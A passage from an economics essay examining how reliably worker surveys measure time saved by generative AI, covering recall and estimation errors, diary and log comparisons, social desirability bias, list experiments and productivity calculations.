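Other researchers ask about individual tasks, and the reported gains are much larger. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2025) developed a survey that asked workers to estimate how long various tasks take them with and without generative AI. The first American wave had over 4,200 respondents. The average estimate was shorter with AI for every task on the list.

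In a November 2025 blog post, *Survey evidence on the labour market impacts of generative AI*, an economics blogger calls the data behind these results "very fishy". The blogger points out that almost every task supposedly takes between 25 and 39 minutes with AI, whether it is writing, persuasion or repair work, and suspects that respondents anchored on 30 minutes, meaning that they started from that convenient number and stayed close to it.

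The post also compares how much the times vary from task to task, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) divided by the average. This was 0.226 for the times without AI and 0.109 for the times with AI. If AI sped up every task by the same factor, the two would be equal. For example, tasks of 40, 60 and 80 minutes might take 20, 30 and 40 minutes with AI, so the spread would halve along with the average. The coefficient would halve only if AI saved proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, or if people gave much the same answer regardless of the task.

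The answers may also cluster at half an hour because that is the length of a typical chatbot session. "Writing" has no natural length, so respondents must decide how large a piece of writing to imagine, and they may think of a typical session and report its length correctly. They would still be guessing how long the work would take without AI, and the whole gain depends on that guess.

The blogger also finds it hard to believe that repair work shows one of the largest gains. This seems to me a weaker reason for doubt than the clustering. A chatbot can help a mechanic interpret an error code or find the right page of a manual, even though it can't do the physical work. If the figure reflects only repairs for which people chose to use AI, a large gain is quite possible, but it wouldn't apply to repair work in general. I still would not rely on these data for the size of the gain on any particular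 task.

### How a threefold gain becomes 1%

Very large gains also appear elsewhere. The technical workers whom METR surveyed reported that AI made them about three times as fast. That looks incompatible with a saving of 1% or 2% of working hours, but most of the gap disappears once the figures refer to the same thing. Suppose AI cuts a task from 90 minutes to 30, and a user does two such tasks a week:

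| Gain to | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 90 minutes ÷ 30 minutes | Three times as fast |
| The user's week | 2 hours saved ÷ 40 hours | 5% |
| All workers, if a quarter are users | 5% × 0.25 | 1.25% |
| All workers, if 39% are users | 5% × 0.39 | About 2% |

The last three results are close to what the RPS found. Accurate reports can therefore show both a threefold gain on a few tasks and a small saving across the workforce.

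Unlike actual users in the RPS, however, the user in this example spends only one hour a week on tasks with AI. In November 2024, actual users spent between 6.0% and 24.9% of their working hours with it, or 2.4 to 10 hours of a 40-hour week. If AI had tripled their speed on all of that work, they would have saved at least 4.8 hours, more than twice the 2.2 hours they reported. Either AI greatly speeds up only some of the work that people use it for, or at least one set of answers is wrong.

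Some RPS respondents do report savings on this scale. In the waves from February to August 2025, about 79% of people who had used AI on just one day of the week had used it for less than an hour, but 49% of this same group said it had saved them two hours or more. Even if everyone who had used AI for an hour or more reported savings that large, at least 27% of the group must have reported them with less than an hour of use.

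This is possible, because a chatbot can take a minute to summarise a document that takes two hours to read. The survey also counts only time spent actively using AI, not the time a worker spends finishing the task by herself. But the same pattern would appear if people found it hard to imagine that a useful tool had saved them only 20 minutes.

### From hours saved to national output

Bick and colleagues used the November 2024 answers to estimate how much generative AI could raise the productivity of the whole economy. Their calculation starts with the 1.4% of hours saved, adjusts that figure upward, and then lowers it to a final estimate of 1.1%.

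The saving in the RPS rises from 1.4% to 1.9% when the economists weight each hour by the worker's wage, because AI users earn more than other workers on average. For example, a firm might have two employees who each work 40 hours a week. Dana, the analyst from the first section, earns $60 an hour and saves three hours with AI. Her colleague in the warehouse earns $20 an hour and saves none. Together they save 3 of 80 hours, or 3.8%. But Dana's three hours are worth $180 of the firm's $3,200 weekly wage bill, so the weighted saving is 5.6%.

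This step assumes that wages measure what an hour of work is worth to production, as they would in a perfectly competitive labour market. It also assumes that workers can replace one another, so that one extra hour from Dana is worth exactly three from her colleague. But a firm may have little use for more analysis if nobody has time to pack the boxes. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that the gain would be smaller if workers were imperfect substitutes.

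The result comes down again because production needs more than labour. The economists treat the saved hours as additional labour, and assume that equipment, buildings, other technology and the hours people work all stay the same. In their model, 1% more labour then raises output by labour's share of production costs. They take a share of 0.57 from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who adjusted it for the industries most exposed to AI:

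gain in output = 0.57 × 1.9% = 1.1%

If businesses also expanded their equipment and buildings by 1.9%, the same model would give the full 1.9%. The 1.1% is therefore an estimate for the short run, before firms have had time to invest.

Bick and colleagues have since updated the estimate. According to Quality Digest, the early 2025 waves implied a gain of up to 1.3%. A more elaborate model in their slides, which they label very preliminary, gives 2.0%, or 1.2% after adjusting for labour's share. Applying the original method to the second quarter of 2026 gives about 1.7%, assuming that wage differences between users and non-users have not changed. All these estimates start from the same survey question, so they cannot confirm one another.

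The economists also calculated that workers are 33% more productive in each hour that they use generative AI, which means they get as much done in that hour as in an hour and 20 minutes without it. This figure applies only to the hours they spend using AI. Over a user's whole week, the gain is still the 5.4% that the survey found.

To get the 33%, Bick and colleagues divided the saving by the share of working hours that people spend with AI. The survey does not ask for this share directly. A respondent might say, for example, that she used AI on several days but not all, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. At the low end, this means two days of 15 minutes, or 1.3% of a 40-hour week. At the high end, it means four days of an hour, or 10%. Across all workers, the range is 1.3% to 5.4% of hours. The economists took the midpoint for each worker and weighted it by wages, which gave 5.7%:

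gain per hour of use = 1.9% ÷ 5.7% = 33%

The midpoint is a reasonable choice, but the data don't show that it is correct. With the unweighted figures, a saving of 1.4% gives anywhere from 26% (1.4 ÷ 5.4) to 108% (1.4 ÷ 1.3).

Bick and colleagues point out that their 33% is close to the average gain of 27% in several randomised experiments. That makes the 2024 answers more credible, although the range is wide enough that the match could be partly luck. The papers on these experiments appeared in 2023 and 2024 and tested tools that have long since been overtaken, so we can't use them to judge whether the 2026 answers are about right.

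Acemoglu's own estimate of the gain to the economy was 0.7%, and the two calculations differ in only two numbers:

Acemoglu: 27% gain × 4.6% of tasks × 0.57 = 0.7%

Bick and colleagues: 33% gain × 5.7% of hours × 0.57 = 1.1%

Acemoglu took the first number from experiments and the second from experts' predictions about which tasks AI would affect, while Bick and colleagues took both from the survey. Acemoglu also expected the gain to take ten years, whereas the survey covers AI use in 2024.

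The 1.1% gain depends more on two assumptions than on any of the technical ones: that workers spend all the time they save on additional production, and that their estimates of that time are right on average. The economists themselves warn about the first assumption. Many people use AI without their employer's knowledge and may take the saved time as a break, which adds nothing to output. If workers used only half of the saved time for more work, the gain would fall to about 0.55%. If they had also reported twice the time they actually saved, it would be less than 0.3%.

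## Can workers remember and estimate how much time AI saved them?

Estimates of AI's effect on the economy often start from workers' own answers, so they depend on whether people can judge how much longer their week would have been without AI. Robinson, Chenu and Alvarez (2002), in *Measuring the complexity of hours at work*, report that most people take 3 to 10 seconds to say how many hours they work. In that time they would have to decide what counts as work, recall each period of it over seven days and add up the hours. Estimating time saved is harder, because respondents must also imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI.

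Suppose Dana, the analyst in the earlier example, gets such a question on a Monday. The week before, AI helped her finish a client report in five hours, including an hour of corrections, instead of eight. She also asked a chatbot a dozen small questions. She then had it reconcile a spreadsheet, spent 40 minutes discovering that the totals were wrong, and did the job by hand.

| Use of AI | Time without AI | Time with AI | True saving | What Dana remembers saving |
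|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client report | 8 hours | 5 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours ("from nine hours down to four") |
| Twelve small questions | 60 minutes | 36 minutes | 24 minutes | Nothing |
| Spreadsheet | 60 minutes | 100 minutes | −40 minutes | Nothing |
| Total | 10 hours | 7 hours 16 minutes | 2 hours 44 minutes | 5 hours |

To answer correctly, Dana must recall each time she used AI, recall how long the task took, estimate how long the same task would have taken without AI, add up the differences and pick an answer from the list. She can make a mistake at any step.

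### From memory to an answer

Dana forgets the twelve small questions because each took only three minutes. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, explain that people find it especially hard to recall things they do often and in between other activities. A lot of AI use fits that description. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues found that on days when workers used generative AI, 21% used it for less than 15 minutes and another 47% for between 15 minutes and an hour. Forgetting short, successful uses makes the reported saving too low, while forgetting failures like the spreadsheet makes it too high.

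Dana also remembers the four hours of drafting but not the hour of corrections. An experiment with very small tasks suggests that people easily overlook the time it takes to use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group of people to predict how long such tasks would take and had other people do them. The predictions for working with AI averaged 43 seconds, but the tasks took 86, including 49 seconds to write the prompt. However, these were forecasts, and people who have just done a task may better judge how long it took. Writing a prompt also takes a much smaller share of the time for a five-hour report than for a sum like 27 + 56, one of the tasks in the experiment.

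In this experiment, people estimated the time without AI more accurately than the time with it. They predicted 99 seconds without AI, and the tasks actually took 94. But these were tasks like sums and spell-checks, which everybody has done unaided for years. Dana may not have written a client report without AI since 2024, and a colleague who joined last year may never have done so. Even if Dana remembers exactly how long a report took her in 2024, that figure might mislead her if she is now out of practice.

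Subtracting one estimate from the other then magnifies these errors. Suppose Dana thinks the report would have taken nine hours without AI, when it would really have taken eight, and that it took four hours with AI, when it really took five. These two one-hour errors raise the estimated saving from three hours to five, which is 67% too high. The problem is worse for a whole week. The average user in the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) reported saving about 2.2 hours, which implies a week of 42.2 hours without AI. A 5% error in estimating those 42.2 hours would be about as large as the entire saving.

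Finally, Dana has to choose an answer. Her true saving of 2 hours and 44 minutes falls between two options on the Census Bureau's scale, "one to two hours" and "three to four hours", so she would have to round even if she had calculated perfectly. Many people probably don't calculate at all. Robinson, Chenu and Alvarez think that workers often fall back on a norm, such as the 40-hour week, when asked about their hours. There is no such norm for time saved with AI, but workers can instead use a round number, as the cluster of answers near 30 minutes in one survey suggests, or a figure they have heard from their employer.

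### Recalled hours and time diaries

Researchers have spent decades checking how well people report their working hours, which is easier than estimating time saved because those hours actually happened. The usual check is a time diary, in which people list what they did the previous day and for how long. The entries have to add up to 24 hours, while estimates have no such limit. When researchers asked people how much time they spend on each of their activities in a week, the totals averaged 187 hours in one study and more than 230 in another, although a week has only 168.

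*The overestimated workweek* (Robinson and Bostrom, 1994) compared American workers' estimates of their weekly hours with time diaries. The estimates were higher by 1.3 hours a week in 1965, 3.6 in 1975 and 6.2 in 1985, according to *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011). French workers in 1998–99 estimated that they worked 39.4 hours a week, while their diaries showed 35.8. A grid on which they noted when they started and stopped work each day gave 37.1.

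Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, found that the size of the error depends heavily on the question. They used American data from 2003 to 2007, for people who had both answered questions about their hours and completed a diary:

| Question | Hours reported | Hours in diary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hours, asked in a survey on time use | 41.2 | 37.5 | +3.7 |
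| Usual hours, asked in the Current Population Survey (CPS) | 40.4 | 38.4 | +2.0 |
| Hours last week, asked in the CPS | 39.7 | 39.5 | +0.2 |
| The same, using only diaries from comparable weeks of the month | 39.7 | 40.7 | −0.9 |

Robinson and colleagues had used the same data and found that people overestimated their hours by about three on all three questions. But their main table contains errors. For one group of full-time workers, it gives an overall average of 43.5 hours, which is impossible because the averages for women (43.9) and men (46.7) are both higher. Frazis and Stewart's figures are therefore the better guide for those years, although their criticism doesn't affect the French results.

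People probably answer the CPS question about last week well because interviewers first ask about usual hours, then time off, then extra hours, and only then how many hours they actually worked. Practice seems to help too, since people report 1.1 fewer usual hours in their eighth interview than in their first. The RPS copies the CPS questions on working hours, so its figures for those may be quite accurate. But it doesn't ask respondents about the time they lost to failed prompts and corrections before asking how much time AI saved them.

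Using AI is also more like housework than paid work, because people do it in short spells between other things rather than during regular hours. People estimate housework badly. In a study from 1998–2001 that Robinson and colleagues describe, men estimated 23 hours a week and recorded 10 in their diaries, while women estimated 32 and recorded 17. Counting chores that people did alongside something else narrowed the gap by only two or three hours. Asking only about yesterday did not narrow it, so a shorter recall period is not always enough.

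Diary studies have also found that the more working hours people report, the more they overestimate them. In *Measuring Time at Work* (1998), the sociologist Jerry Jacobs argued that this pattern may be a statistical artefact, and Frazis and Stewart show why. It does not necessarily mean that people who work long hours exaggerate most. If 100 workers each save exactly two hours with AI, and half guess one hour while half guess three, the average is right. But everyone who reports three hours is an hour too high, even though they save no more than the others. Similarly, a worker who says that AI saves her 15 hours a week may be right, but overestimates are more common among very high answers than among answers in general.

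### Reported and logged use

Phones and computers log how much people use them, and researchers can compare those logs with what people report. Parry and colleagues combined 66 such comparisons, mostly about phones and social media, and found a correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use, so reports account for only about 14% of the variation in the logs. In the 49 comparisons where they could also check averages, the average report was within 5% of the logged figure in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Overall, reports were 21% higher than logs, but the true difference could be anywhere from 6% below the logs to 54% above them.

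Individual studies can show a much clearer bias. In *Likes and impulsivity*, 71% of participants overestimated their daily screen time, 17% underestimated it, and only 12% chose the right range. The logs are not perfect either, because some count apps running in the background.

Researchers have recently begun similar comparisons for AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines personal questions that people ask chatbots. The researchers asked 52 regular users which of eight roles the chatbot most often played for them, such as editing their writing or making decisions. The participants then donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, about 141,000 messages, and a language model classified them. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named their most frequent use, while random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Participants ranked decision-making third,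 but it was the most common use in the logs. Some of the mismatch may come from the classification, which didn't always agree with human judges, although 92% of participants later accepted their results as accurate.

People do better when they only have to say whether they used AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), randomly chosen students were allowed to use it for a learning task. Permission raised the share who used AI by 65.9 percentage points according to the logs of the ChatGPT accounts provided, and by 60.9 points according to the students' own reports. But students reported using it for drafting and editing less often than the logs showed. They may have forgotten or been reluctant to admit it.

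Yu and colleagues found that people also underestimate how often they will use AI. One group predicted they would use it for 33% of the small tasks, but another group, who were free to choose, used it for 47%. None of these studies compared the minutes of AI use that workers reported with the minutes logged, which would be the most useful check on the surveys. Judging by the results for phones, individual answers would probably be unreliable, but their average could be too high or too low.

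### Easier or faster?

Because AI makes work easier, people may also overestimate how much time it saves them. While a chatbot drafts a letter, Dana can drink her coffee, and those minutes may not feel like work. If she later judges how long the letter took by how hard it was, she will think AI saved more time than it did.

In the second study by Yu and colleagues, AI reduced the mental effort people reported but did not clearly save time. The study randomly assigned participants to do the small tasks with or without AI. Those with AI reported less effort (1.74 compared with 2.36 on a seven-point scale) but were only 7.5 seconds faster, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first study, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 compared with 1.99), and there was no clear difference in time. The second study is the better test because participants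 in the first chose whether to use AI, and those who found a task hard may have been more likely to use it.

The study still doesn't prove that people mistake ease for speed, because different people made the predictions and did the tasks. It would have to show that the people who felt the most relief also overestimated the time saved by the most. A third study, in which some people did two tasks with AI and others did them unaided, comes a little closer. Afterwards, those who had used AI were less likely to think they would be faster on their own. This could be because the tasks felt easy with AI, or because people preferred whatever they had just been doing.

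The BNY Mellon survey from the first section is evidence against the idea that workers simply turn a pleasant experience with AI into a number of hours saved. In that survey, 86% of engineers were satisfied with their coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. Of the 2,898 engineers whose answers Chen and colleagues analysed, nearly 400 were very satisfied even though they reported saving no more than half an hour.

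Interviews with 11 of the bank's developers suggest why someone might like a tool that saves little time. One said that getting help used to mean "poking people individually" and searching through websites. Another no longer visited Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Working without interruptions or having to bother colleagues is valuable even if the work takes just as long.

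So two self-reports from the same people can support opposite conclusions. A manager would think the assistant a great success based on the satisfaction scores alone, but might question renewing the licence based only on the hours. Neither question measures productivity directly, and the answers may not represent all of the bank's engineers, because the roughly 8,000 who completed the larger survey could skip the questions on Copilot, and many did not have access to it.

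### When averages and trends survive

Unreliable answers can still give a reliable average if their errors cancel out, which sometimes seems to happen. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared three weeks of phone logs with the reports of 495 adolescents. Reported and logged use of social media were only moderately correlated. On average, though, reports collected right after the three weeks did not differ significantly from the logs, while reports about the past year did. This favours asking about last week, as the RPS and the Census Bureau do.

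The strongest point in favour of the surveys is that people who report using AI more also report saving more time. Purely random answers would not produce this pattern. People exaggerating both their use and their savings could produce it, but researchers could check for this by measuring use from logs.

Comparisons between other groups are riskier, because some groups may overestimate more than others. Frazis and Stewart found that women and college graduates tend to over-report their working hours. If graduates also overestimate their time savings from AI more than other workers do, surveys will exaggerate the graduates' lead.

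Economists sometimes argue that a biased survey can still show whether something is rising or falling. That is true only if the bias stays the same, and even then it matters what kind of bias it is. Suppose the true saving per user rises from one hour a week to two:

| Bias | First report | Later report | What the survey gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one hour too high | 2 hours | 3 hours | The increase of one hour, but not the doubling |
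| Always twice the true saving | 2 hours | 4 hours | The doubling, but not the increase of one hour |
| One hour too high at first, later accurate | 2 hours | 2 hours | Neither |

The last row could describe what has happened with AI. The reported saving per user has hardly changed since 2024, although the tools are far better. People may have overestimated their savings at first and become more realistic while their true savings grew. Bias also shifted in the diary studies, where the gap between estimated and recorded weekly working hours grew by almost five hours from 1965 to 1985. Over that period, the recorded working week could have shortened by almost five hours while people's survey answers stayed the same.

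Even a constant bias in users' answers can create a false trend when the number of users grows. The reported saving for the whole workforce has risen since late 2024, mainly because more people use AI. Most of that rise would have happened even if AI had saved no time and every user had kept giving the same answer. The rise is therefore good evidence that more people use AI, but little evidence that their answers are right.

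### Asking during the working day

Diaries would solve some of these problems. If Dana recorded her work each evening, she would be more likely to include the small questions, the corrections and the spreadsheet.

Another method is to prompt people at random moments and ask what they are doing. Researchers used to do this with beepers, and a phone would work just as well. If people were using AI at 600 out of 10,000 prompts during working hours, AI use would take up about 6% of working time, and nobody would have to remember anything. This would greatly improve on the RPS, whose broad answer categories put the figure for late 2024 between 1.3% and 5.4%. Prompts could also show how often people rest while the AI works.

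But both methods record only what happened. Dana's diary would show that the report took five hours, and she would still have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Such guesses may be good enough for small, familiar tasks. Yu and colleagues' participants predicted that AI would save them 56 seconds. Subtracting the measured time with AI (86 seconds) from their guess for the time without it (99 seconds) gives a saving of 13 seconds, which is close to the true saving of 7.5. Nobody has shown that people can guess as well for a day-long task that they no longer do without AI.

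Diaries and prompts also have problems. Only about 56% of the people approached for the American Time Use Survey, the government's diary survey, took part in 2003–07. Participants sometimes write down what they normally do instead of what they did. A worker in the middle of an urgent job may ignore a prompt, and if she uses AI mostly for urgent jobs, the results will miss much of her use. Keeping a record may also change her behaviour, for example by making her give up sooner on a chatbot that keeps getting totals wrong.

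## Do workers hide their AI use or exaggerate its benefits?

A diary helps when workers forget how they used AI, but not when they remember and would rather not say. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) distinguish three motives for it. People may fear material consequences, such as losing their job, worry about what others will think, or not want to admit something to themselves. Anonymity can help with the first two motives but not the third.

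This bias varies widely between topics. In one of the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues review, 85% of Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax denied it. In another, 96% of Norwegians' answers about whether they had voted matched the official register. Using AI at work is probably less embarrassing than tax evasion, but the national surveys of AI use have no register to check answers against.

Suppose one of these surveys reaches Dana, the analyst from the earlier examples. Social pressure could affect both whether she says she uses AI and how much time she says it saves her:

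| Dana's answer | Why it might be too low | Why it might be too high |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she uses AI | She fears seeming lazy or replaceable, or the tool is against company rules | Her employer expects everybody to use AI |
| How much time AI saves her | She fears getting more work, or job cuts | She asked for the tool and wants to justify its cost, or her employer counts AI use in performance reviews |

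Only the reasons for hiding AI use have much evidence behind them. The rest are plausible, but mostly conjecture.

### Students and their peers

*Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) used indirect questioning to test whether people underreport their AI use. This method asks people about their peers to learn what they may not admit about themselves. Of 338 undergraduates surveyed at the University of Chicago, about 60% said they used AI themselves, but the figure for their peers was about 90%. The University of Chicago explains that the two figures should be close if everyone answers accurately, because the respondents and their peers belong to the same population.

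The survey also asked how often students used AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says the most common answer students gave about themselves was zero to one day a week, while the median answer about others was four to five days.

The researchers then showed the 60% and 90% figures to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap. Most cited shame or a fear of seeming incompetent. According to The Hechinger Report, respondents said admitting AI use was like admitting that you are "lazy" or "not able to complete coursework independently". One thought students feared expulsion. Ling and colleagues conclude that social desirability bias is a major cause of the gap. Imas believes the true share of users is close to 90%, but acknowledges that only data from students' computers could settle the question.

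But students may overestimate how many of their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report notes that they often overestimate their peers' heavy drinking, drug use and casual sex. AI use is also easy to see, because chatbots are open on laptops all over campus. The follow-up survey can't rule out overestimation, because its respondents were guessing about other people's motives. One of them suggested that a small group of heavy users had led everyone else to think that most students used AI.

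The wording of the question may also explain part of the gap. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of respondents who believed that the average student uses AI, not as an estimate of how many students do. If 60% of students used AI, the typical student would be a user, and every respondent could correctly say so. The survey would then show 60% for respondents' own use and 100% for the average student's, without anyone lying. The difference in days per week is harder to explain this way, but respondents could still produce it by overestimating their peers' use.

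Even if students hide their AI use, workers may not. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay may be breaking a rule, and misses the practice the essay was meant to provide. But Dana's client report is useful to her employer whether she or a chatbot drafted it. Many employers also want their staff to use AI, and Imas points out that workers at these companies might claim to use it more than they do.

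### How colleagues judge AI users

Workers have some reason to hide their AI use. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others did see them that way. Participants judged AI users more harshly than people who had got help from a colleague or from other software, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* (Fuqua School of Business).

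The penalty seems to depend on who is judging. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier poster by the same researchers, describes a hiring task in which participants had a real stake in choosing well. Participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

Whether workers hide their AI use may also depend on who is being judged. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues had reviewers rate an engineer's competence based on the same piece of code. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI gave ratings that were 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. If these groups expect harsher treatment and hide their AI use more often, surveys will exaggerate how far their AI use lags behind that of young men.

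In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether such worries change what workers do. He hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist's ratings helped decide who could return for a second job at double the pay. Almog told one randomly chosen group that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told other groups that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

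Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their AI use was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Accuracy was also lower when the specialist could see their AI use, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%, even though Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task. The workers had some reason to worry about how their AI use would look. When Almog rehired some of them to rate one another, they marked a colleague down slightly more for following three additional AI recommendations than for one wrong answer, although their own pay depended only on the colleague's accuracy.

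This experiment shows that workers avoid AI, not that they lie about using it. Stigma can reduce AI use without making surveys less accurate. A worker who stops using a chatbot because her manager can see her screen is telling the truth if she then tells the Census Bureau that she doesn't use AI.

### Secrets from the boss

Some workers hide their AI use from their managers. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had conducted with an AI interviewer. One software developer said that developers at the company shared their tools openly with each other but "completely hide it from management". The developer had finished one task in 16 minutes, kept this from the employer and taken the rest of the day off for a long weekend. Some consultants who charged clients a fixed price also hid how much time they saved with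 AI, but told their peers how they worked.

Yet all of these people told the interviewer about their AI use. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that the AI interviewer could not punish anyone and had no stake in whether they were competent. The same is largely true of a survey by the Census Bureau or a university, so these interviews don't show that the developer would also deny using AI in a survey.

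Surveys that ask directly about concealment have the same limitation, because they cannot count people who won't admit it to a researcher. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 language model users (62%) said they had used one secretly. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study with the consulting firm KPMG. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that 58% of employees said they intentionally used AI at work, and that almost half of users admitted to doing so inappropriately.

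### Confessing without being caught

A list experiment tries to count those people too. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 workers into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I commute by train" and "I have changed jobs since 2023". The second sees the same three plus "I use AI at work". Workers report only how many statements are true for them, so nobody can tell whether AI use is one of the two for a worker who answers "two". If the average is 1.4 in the first group and 1.9 in the second, the difference of 0.5 means that about 50% of workers use AI.

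List experiments sometimes produce much higher figures than direct questions. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 Vietnamese students in May 2023. Asked directly, 9.6% said they had cheated with ChatGPT. The list experiment put the figure at 23.7%, because the average number of items students reported rose from 1.821 to 2.058 when the list included cheating. But the two methods gave almost the same result for the share of students who intended to cheat in future (22.5% and 21.6%).

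These estimates are very imprecise. The 23.7% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points, and the estimated share of women in their first two years who had cheated is about minus 10%, which is impossible. Cheating can also lead to expulsion, so students have far more reason to hide it than most workers have to hide their chatbot use.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found much less concealment among 2,500 online workers who take part in paid studies on the platform Prolific. Asked directly, 11.3% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave 14.2%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

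However, chat logs suggest that both figures are far too low. A separate group of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their chat histories and Prolific records. Sehgal and colleagues found that 68.4% of them had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study. About 63% of survey respondents also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the donors, at least 43% of everyone surveyed (0.63 × 0.684) had used AI on a study, three times the list experiment's estimate.

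Forgetting could explain much of this gap. The donors had completed about 1,750 studies each, and ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of them. 13.5% of donors had used it for 2% or more of their studies. Someone who used a chatbot for a few short questionnaires two years ago may honestly answer no. A list experiment makes it safer to admit secret use, but it doesn't correct for forgetting.

Lists can also confuse people. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked list experiments against records for each respondent, and in both the list was less accurate than a direct question. Among the Ugandan businesses, about 18% of the reports of tax evasion from the list were false, compared with 5% of those from direct questions. In the other study, about voting, some respondents seem to have given a plausible number without really doing the task.

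Such careless answers can also inflate the estimate. A person who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, so each careless respondent counts, on average, as half an AI user. If 20% of respondents answered at random and nobody in the survey had ever used AI, the list experiment would still find that 10% had. Sehgal and colleagues made respondents practise on an example first, which should reduce the problem. But if about 8% had answered at random, that alone would account for the gap between 11.3% and 14.2%.

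A higher figure from a list experiment is not necessarily closer to the truth. The emphasis on secrecy can make a harmless question seem suspicious, and the method can't correct for people not wanting to admit to themselves how much they rely on AI.

Some respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) may have denied knowing about generative AI to avoid more questions rather than out of shame.

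### The pressure to report a large saving

There is much less evidence on whether social pressure distorts the hours workers say they save. One possible cause of distortion is an experimenter demand effect, in which people guess what a researcher expects and adjust their answers to match. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI implies that it would have taken longer, so respondents who want to be helpful might answer with an hour or two. The technical workers who answered METR's long questionnaire could also guess that METR was interested in large gains, while METR's own staff reported smaller ones.

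Researchers can measure this effect by creating it deliberately, as the economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth have done in other experiments. In a survey, they could tell a random half of respondents that they expect AI to save a lot of time, and the other half that they expect it to save very little. If the first group reported saving two and a half hours on average and the second reported two, even open hints would have made a difference of only half an hour, and the unspoken hints in an ordinary survey would probably matter less. None of the surveys of time saved described so far included such a test.

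Employers' enthusiasm for AI could also inflate workers' reports of its benefits. One lecturer in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would not tell colleagues about a failed experiment with AI because they "are in love with AI". If others do the same, workers hear mostly about AI's successes and may come to think that a small saving reflects badly on them. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that in companies that celebrate AI, colleagues hardly see AI users as lazy and rate them as more efficient than people who don't disclose any AI use. Claiming a large saving there may well help a worker's career. But Atlassian sells workplace software with AI features, so it has an interest in this result.

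Most of the BNY Mellon engineers reported only small savings, even though their employer had paid for the coding assistant. Either they felt little pressure to exaggerate, or the true savings were even smaller.

Workers could just as plausibly feel pressure to understate their gains. A worker who tells her employer that AI saves her ten hours a week may get ten more hours of work, or may see a colleague lose their job. The developer who took a long weekend had good reason to hide how quickly the task went. This pressure matters most in surveys that employers run, because the RPS and the Census Bureau don't pass individual answers to anyone's manager.

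A list experiment could also test whether workers exaggerate or conceal the time AI saves them, if the extra statement were "AI saves me at least three hours a week" instead of "I use AI at work". A much lower share agreeing in the list than in response to a direct question would suggest exaggeration, and a much higher share would suggest concealment. The sample would have to be very large, and the result would still depend on workers' own estimates of the time they save.

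### When two errors partly cancel

Suppose that social pressure leads workers to understate their AI use and overstate how much it helps. In an invented economy, 60% of workers use AI and truly save 2% of their hours, but only 45% admit to using it, and they report saving 4%:

| Figures used | Share of workers using AI | Saving per user | Saving for all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
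| Survey answers | 45% | 4% | 1.8% |
| Survey answers, with only AI use corrected | 60% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Survey answers, with only the saving corrected | 45% | 2% | 0.9% |

Users report twice their true saving, but the survey misses a quarter of the users, so the estimate for the whole workforce is only 50% too high. Adding the missing users at the reported 4% would raise the estimate to 2.4%, twice the true figure. Correcting only the undercount, the error with better evidence behind it, could therefore make the estimate worse.

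Correcting AI use alone would help, however, if workers understated both their use and their savings. If the 45% who admit to using AI reported saving only 1.5%, the survey estimate would be about 0.7%. Adding the missing users would raise it to 0.9%, which is closer to the true 1.2%. Until somebody measures how social pressure affects the reported hours, we cannot say whether correcting AI use alone would improve the national estimates.

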